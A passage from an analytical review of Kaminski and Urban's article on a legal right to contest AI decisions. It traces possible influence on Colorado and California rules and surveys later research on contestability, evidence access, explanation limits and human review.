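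Colorado's 2026 act defines ADMT as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output". California's definition, finalized the previous September, opens with nearly the same words, and the match is distinctive enough to suggest that Colorado borrowed them. Urban chaired the agency that issued California's definition, but borrowing it would not connect Colorado's right to review with her article.

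Like the 2026 act, the failed 2025 bill had the 30-day deadline and tied the right to correct data to the state's 2021 privacy act. The draft rules treat a reference to a business's "internal standards or policies" as an insufficient reason for a decision, and federal rules on credit denials have long done so in almost identical words. Lawmakers and regulators could have taken much of this from existing American statutes without reading any theory of contestation.

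Colorado's overlapping laws may make a decision harder to contest. In a comment to the attorney general, the privacy think tank FPF (2026) warned that someone could be left without an explanation, an opt-out or an appeal if only one of the state's privacy act and ADMT act covers the decision. A drafter using the article's checklist would presumably have tried to keep those protections together.

Testimony at the bill hearings, the working group's papers or the public comments on the rules could still document a link to Kaminski or Urban. Without such a record, the only known connection is that Colorado's laws resemble the article. The same applies to Minnesota's right to question a result and to Connecticut's version of it, since neither statute cites a source.

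## How have researchers used and challenged the article?

Researchers mostly cite *The Right to Contest AI* as a source on the law or for its account of what a fair challenge requires. They use its most original part, the contestation archetypes, much less. This is based on six citing works from 2024 to 2026, which show a range of uses but not how common each one is. The strongest challenges to the article's ideas come from authors who were mainly arguing with someone else.

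### Law and ethics

Some researchers cite the article only in passing. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) cites it in half a sentence to support the point that a legal right to contest gives people some protection from algorithmic decisions. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) cites it once, for the observation that the GDPR's right to contest is "barely articulated". Either paper could have made the same argument by citing a different legal article.

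Stewart's preprint *Beyond Explanation* (2026) offers new evidence to complement the article's analysis of the GDPR. Its reference list credits the article to Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, omitting Urban. The title, journal and page numbers match, so the reference still identifies the article, but a search for Urban's name would miss it.

Svetlichnaya uses the article mainly as background for comparing the approaches of international bodies with those of five countries. Svetlichnaya finds no explicit right to contest AI decisions in Russia or China. The section on the United States is less reliable because it overlooks California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which the state had approved in September 2025.

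The comparison shows that the EU's 2021 proposal for a consumer credit directive would have let borrowers "contest" an automated credit assessment, but the directive adopted in 2023 lets them "request a review". California and Colorado also avoided the word "contest". The practical difference may be small, since the reviewer's duties matter most.

Kaminski and Urban's archetypes would have suited Svetlichnaya's comparison of Brazil's law with a New York bill introduced in January 2025. Brazil's law lets people request a review but gives little detail about how it works. The New York bill would let them formally contest a decision, submit information and get human review, with a response within 45 days. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, Brazil's law is close to a standard and the New York bill is close to a rule. Svetlichnaya notes that the New York bill is more specific but compares the two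 by country rather than by archetype.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* relies on the article most, for the argument that contestation protects substantive rights and for the archetypes. It adds that the organization should have to show its decision was fair, so that the person doesn't have to prove it was unfair.

Their own typology sets the archetypes aside and sorts contestation by who does it: the team that develops a system, the organization that uses it, or an outside body that oversees it. The researchers had worked alongside developers of AI for police intelligence in Germany and noticed that a designer tends to see contestability as a way to improve a system, and abandoning the project as a failure. But abandonment might be the best outcome for the people affected, and an appeal against a single decision is a poor way to achieve it.

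### Contestability as a design requirement

A legal right to contest obliges an organization to hear a challenge, and designers ask what the system needs for that challenge to work. The same researchers show how to turn a general value into something a developer can build. They start with a value such as justice and treat contestability as one criterion for meeting it. They then divide contestability into indicators, including that a challenge has consequences, and tie each one to something observable, such as a working process for correcting results. An auditor can check whether that process exists.

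This line of work is older than Kaminski and Urban's article. *Conceptualising Contestability*, published earlier the same year, reviewed existing research. In 2017, Tad Hirsch and colleagues worked on software that evaluates psychotherapists, and wanted the therapists to be able to correct its errors and record their disagreement. They recommended testing the model's accuracy, making its output traceable, training users and monitoring the system for wider problems. In 2019, Marco Almada proposed "contestability by design", in which a representative group of affected people would help design the system before it made decisions about them.

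In 2019, Australia also made contestability one of eight principles in its draft AI ethics framework. Lyons and colleagues analyzed 65 of the public submissions on the draft and found that people expected to contest an algorithm's decision in much the same way as a human's. A legal scholar could reach the same view by reasoning from due process, so the agreement between the two fields isn't evidence that either drew on the other.

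Balayn and colleagues want to extend contestability along the whole AI value chain, from the extraction of raw materials to the effects on society and the environment. Their paper proposes a one-day workshop, so it sets out questions and reports no findings. One example of this broader contestation is the protests against data centers in Chile, Ireland and the Netherlands. An individual right to contest AI decisions would not help those protesters, because no AI system has made a decision about them.

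The value chain also complicates ordinary disputes. A landlord may reject a tenant because of a score from a screening company, which bought its model from one firm and its data from another. If the score is wrong, each party can blame the next. Kaminski and Urban's individual right could at least make one of them answer the complaint, as in their American examples. A card issuer, for instance, has to handle a billing dispute even if the merchant made the mistake.

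### What people want when they contest a decision

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked potential targets of an automated system what they would need to challenge it. Four of the six authors of this Delft University of Technology study also helped write the workshop proposal, so the two citations of Kaminski and Urban are not fully independent.

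The case was a system that Amsterdam proposed in 2019 to detect illegal holiday rentals. After someone reported an address, a model would estimate the probability of an illegal rental from data on the residents, the building and earlier cases. Civil servants would then decide whether to investigate. The pandemic delayed the data collection, and the city had not deployed the system by January 2024.

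In the summer of 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their own homes, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Seven had low knowledge of AI, seven medium and seven high. Each participant read a fictional news story about the system, then a warning letter that appeared to come from the city where they rented out their home, and finally a sheet explaining how the system worked. The letter warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone.

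The study cites Kaminski and Urban for the letter's three main elements, which are notice, a right to be heard and reasons. The citation documents the article's influence on the experiment's design, but that influence is modest because older due process law contains all three elements.

The interviews produced three main findings:

- **People need help to make sense of a decision.** Everyone first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The sheet gave scores for different factors, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous, but these didn't tell anyone what they had done wrong. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one participant said.
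- **People want support when they contest.** They generally preferred a human reviewer, and many also wanted an independent third party who understood both law and data science. They would deal with their own case individually, but thought a challenge to the system itself would work better as a group.
- **People don't think the city's errors are theirs to fix.** One wanted staff to contest the system's output before sending any letter. A few wanted compensation for the time a false accusation would cost them.

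The first finding suggests that an accurate explanation can still be useless. Participants wanted a justification that included the rule they had supposedly broken and the evidence for it. Most of those who knew little about AI had no interest in how the model worked. Only people with experience in AI fairness wanted to question how the developers had built it.

The third finding is a problem for any individual right, because it relies on the people affected to find the mistakes. Kaminski and Urban could reply that they want the right in addition to audits and impact assessments. That reply is weaker in a state like Colorado, whose 2026 act dropped most of the systemic checks.

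All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and none had actually received a warning. A few admitted that they wouldn't have read the information sheet outside the interview, so actual recipients would probably ask fewer questions about the system. Yurrita and colleagues also caution against applying the results beyond public enforcement. The study therefore provides little evidence about private employers and lenders, the groups Kaminski and Urban most wanted the right to cover.

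### Getting evidence before a lawsuit

Stewart argues that people who receive an explanation often can't use it. For example, a lender may tell an applicant that her debts are too high for her income. She understands the reason, but can't check the lender's calculation, compare herself with similar applicants or see whether a correction would change the result. She could demand evidence in a lawsuit, but most disputes never become lawsuits.

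The preprint distinguishes five ways in which contestation can fail. Kaminski and Urban's proposal has an answer to four of them:

| Failure | Example | Closest part of the article's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Opacity** | An application fails and nobody says why | Notice and explanation |
| **Explanation without evidence** | The applicant can't check the stated reason | No separate item |
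| **Evidence without a forum** | A platform removes a post and offers no appeal | Human review |
| **A forum without standards** | Reviewers can decide however they like | A substantive right |
| **Standards without remedies** | A credit bureau admits an error but keeps the record | A process for correcting the outcome |

To show that evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 in which they had at least partial access to evidence, but in only 1 of the 11 in which they had none. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. All four challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost.

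These numbers are much weaker than they look. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and that strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. One person did all the coding. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims were general. That rule would tend to put stronger cases in the group with access.

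Stewart also seems to have miscoded some cases. He lists *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh* among those in which challengers had full access to the algorithm, but the courts decided both on whether the complaint stated a valid claim, before the plaintiffs could obtain internal evidence.

The proposed remedy, "counterfactual interrogation", doesn't depend on the statistics. It would let a person change details of their own application and see how the system's output changed, without seeing the model itself. They would have 30 days to request access and could run up to 50 tests. In Stewart's example, hiring software with a passing score of 0.60 gives Maria, a 58-year-old applicant, a score of 0.42. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

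The dismissed warehouse worker from the earlier examples could test whether the three false absences mattered by removing them and seeing whether the software would still have dismissed her. She would still need her payslips to prove that the absences were false.

Stewart concedes that many people would need professional help to choose useful tests. A company might also program its system to behave better during tests, as carmakers did to cheat on emissions tests.

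Kaminski and Urban could accept most of Stewart's criticism and use it to fill in their proposal. They already treat transparency as essential, and a contestation rule could include a right to run tests. The Fair Credit Billing Act, one of their models, also provides some evidence before a lawsuit. Under the Act, a card issuer that rejects a dispute must explain why and, on request, send copies of documents that show the debt. The criticism is therefore a serious objection to a right to an explanation alone, but a much weaker one to the article.

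### When an error justifies a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what someone challenging a decision would have to show to get it reversed. They criticize research on explainable AI, which often presents explanations as a way to help people contest decisions.

They distinguish three versions of a decision. For a bank loan, these would be:

- **The normatively correct decision.** The bank approves everyone who would in fact repay.
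- **The epistemically correct decision.** The bank approves a person if $p(x) > \tau$. Here $x$ is the person's true features, such as income and debts, $p(x)$ is the true probability that someone with those features repays, and $\tau$ is the lowest probability the bank accepts.
- **The actual decision.** The bank approves a person if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, where $\hat{p}$ is its model's estimate and $\tilde{x}$ is the data it has on file.

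A person has grounds to contest a decision when it differs from either of the correct ones. The model or the file may be wrong, or the features may leave out something important.

Explanations rarely establish any of this. A counterfactual explanation might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with slightly more income. If everyone agrees that she and an otherwise identical applicant with that income should get the same decision, the bank's model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the richer applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. They reach similar or weaker results for two other popular explanation methods.

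They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The simplest is an error in the data that would change the result if corrected. Another is relevant information that the system did not use. For example, a student flagged by cheating-detection software could produce earlier drafts of the essay.

The third kind is predictive multiplicity, in which models fit the data about equally well but give different predictions for particular people. Developers can usually train many such models. Suppose 70 out of 100 would reject an applicant and 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her.

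This is a good reason to review her case, but it doesn't show that the rejection was probably wrong. If rejection is correct, the 30 models that approved her were wrong. Predictive multiplicity therefore seems a better ground for requiring a review than for deciding its outcome.

Kaminski and Urban can accommodate these arguments even more easily than Stewart's. Explanation is only one item on their checklist, and a person who can correct a record and submit new evidence already has two of the three kinds of grounds. The paper could also strengthen their proposal by helping to define error, which a substantive right requires. The Fair Credit Billing Act defines billing errors, and "incorrect data that changed the result" would be a workable definition for AI decisions.

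The paper assumes that the bank wants to make the correct decision. If a company doesn't want to reopen a case, good evidence may not help much unless the law requires the company to consider it. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such adversarial disputes to future work, though they argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence.

### Whether human review makes decisions better

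In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024), a law professor at the University of San Diego, challenges the assumption that important decisions need a human. The essay criticizes legal requirements for human involvement in general rather than Kaminski and Urban's article. But it also criticizes Article 22 of the GDPR, which contains one of their four models, for restricting automation without requiring it when software does better.

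Lobel wants the law to compare people and machines on performance, scale, opacity, failure detection, potential for improvement, and liability. Where AI clearly performs better, she argues, people should have a right to an automated decision, and the law should sometimes prohibit human intervention. Aviation already has such a rule. Aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

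The demand for a comparison is reasonable. The Delft participants preferred a human reviewer, but that doesn't show that human reviewers make better decisions. Lobel cites experiments in which patients would accept worse health care to have a human decide.

But the examples support less than Lobel claims. It is fairly easy to tell whether two aircraft stayed apart, but much harder to tell whether an employer should have hired someone it rejected. Lobel also cites a study in which algorithmic tools helped caseworkers investigate child abuse and neglect. Because the caseworkers were still involved, the study supports giving people better tools rather than taking people out of the process.

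Kaminski and Urban could also reply that a right to contest doesn't require a human to make the original decision. A lender could automate every decision and review only those that people challenge, which would keep much of the speed and consistency that Lobel values.

It is still unclear whether human review improves decisions. Kaminski and Urban worry that reviewers will defer to the software too readily, while Lobel worries that they will overrule it when it is right. Both can happen, and an organization could check which is more common by measuring how often later evidence supports its reviewers' decisions.

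The case for human review is strongest when the person contesting a decision brings new information. Freiesleben and colleagues show that an ideal decision-maker does at least as well, on average, with more information as with less. Real reviewers aren't ideal, but one who reads the warehouse worker's payslips has information that the attendance software lacked. Lobel's objection is harder to answer when the reviewer has only the file that the software used.
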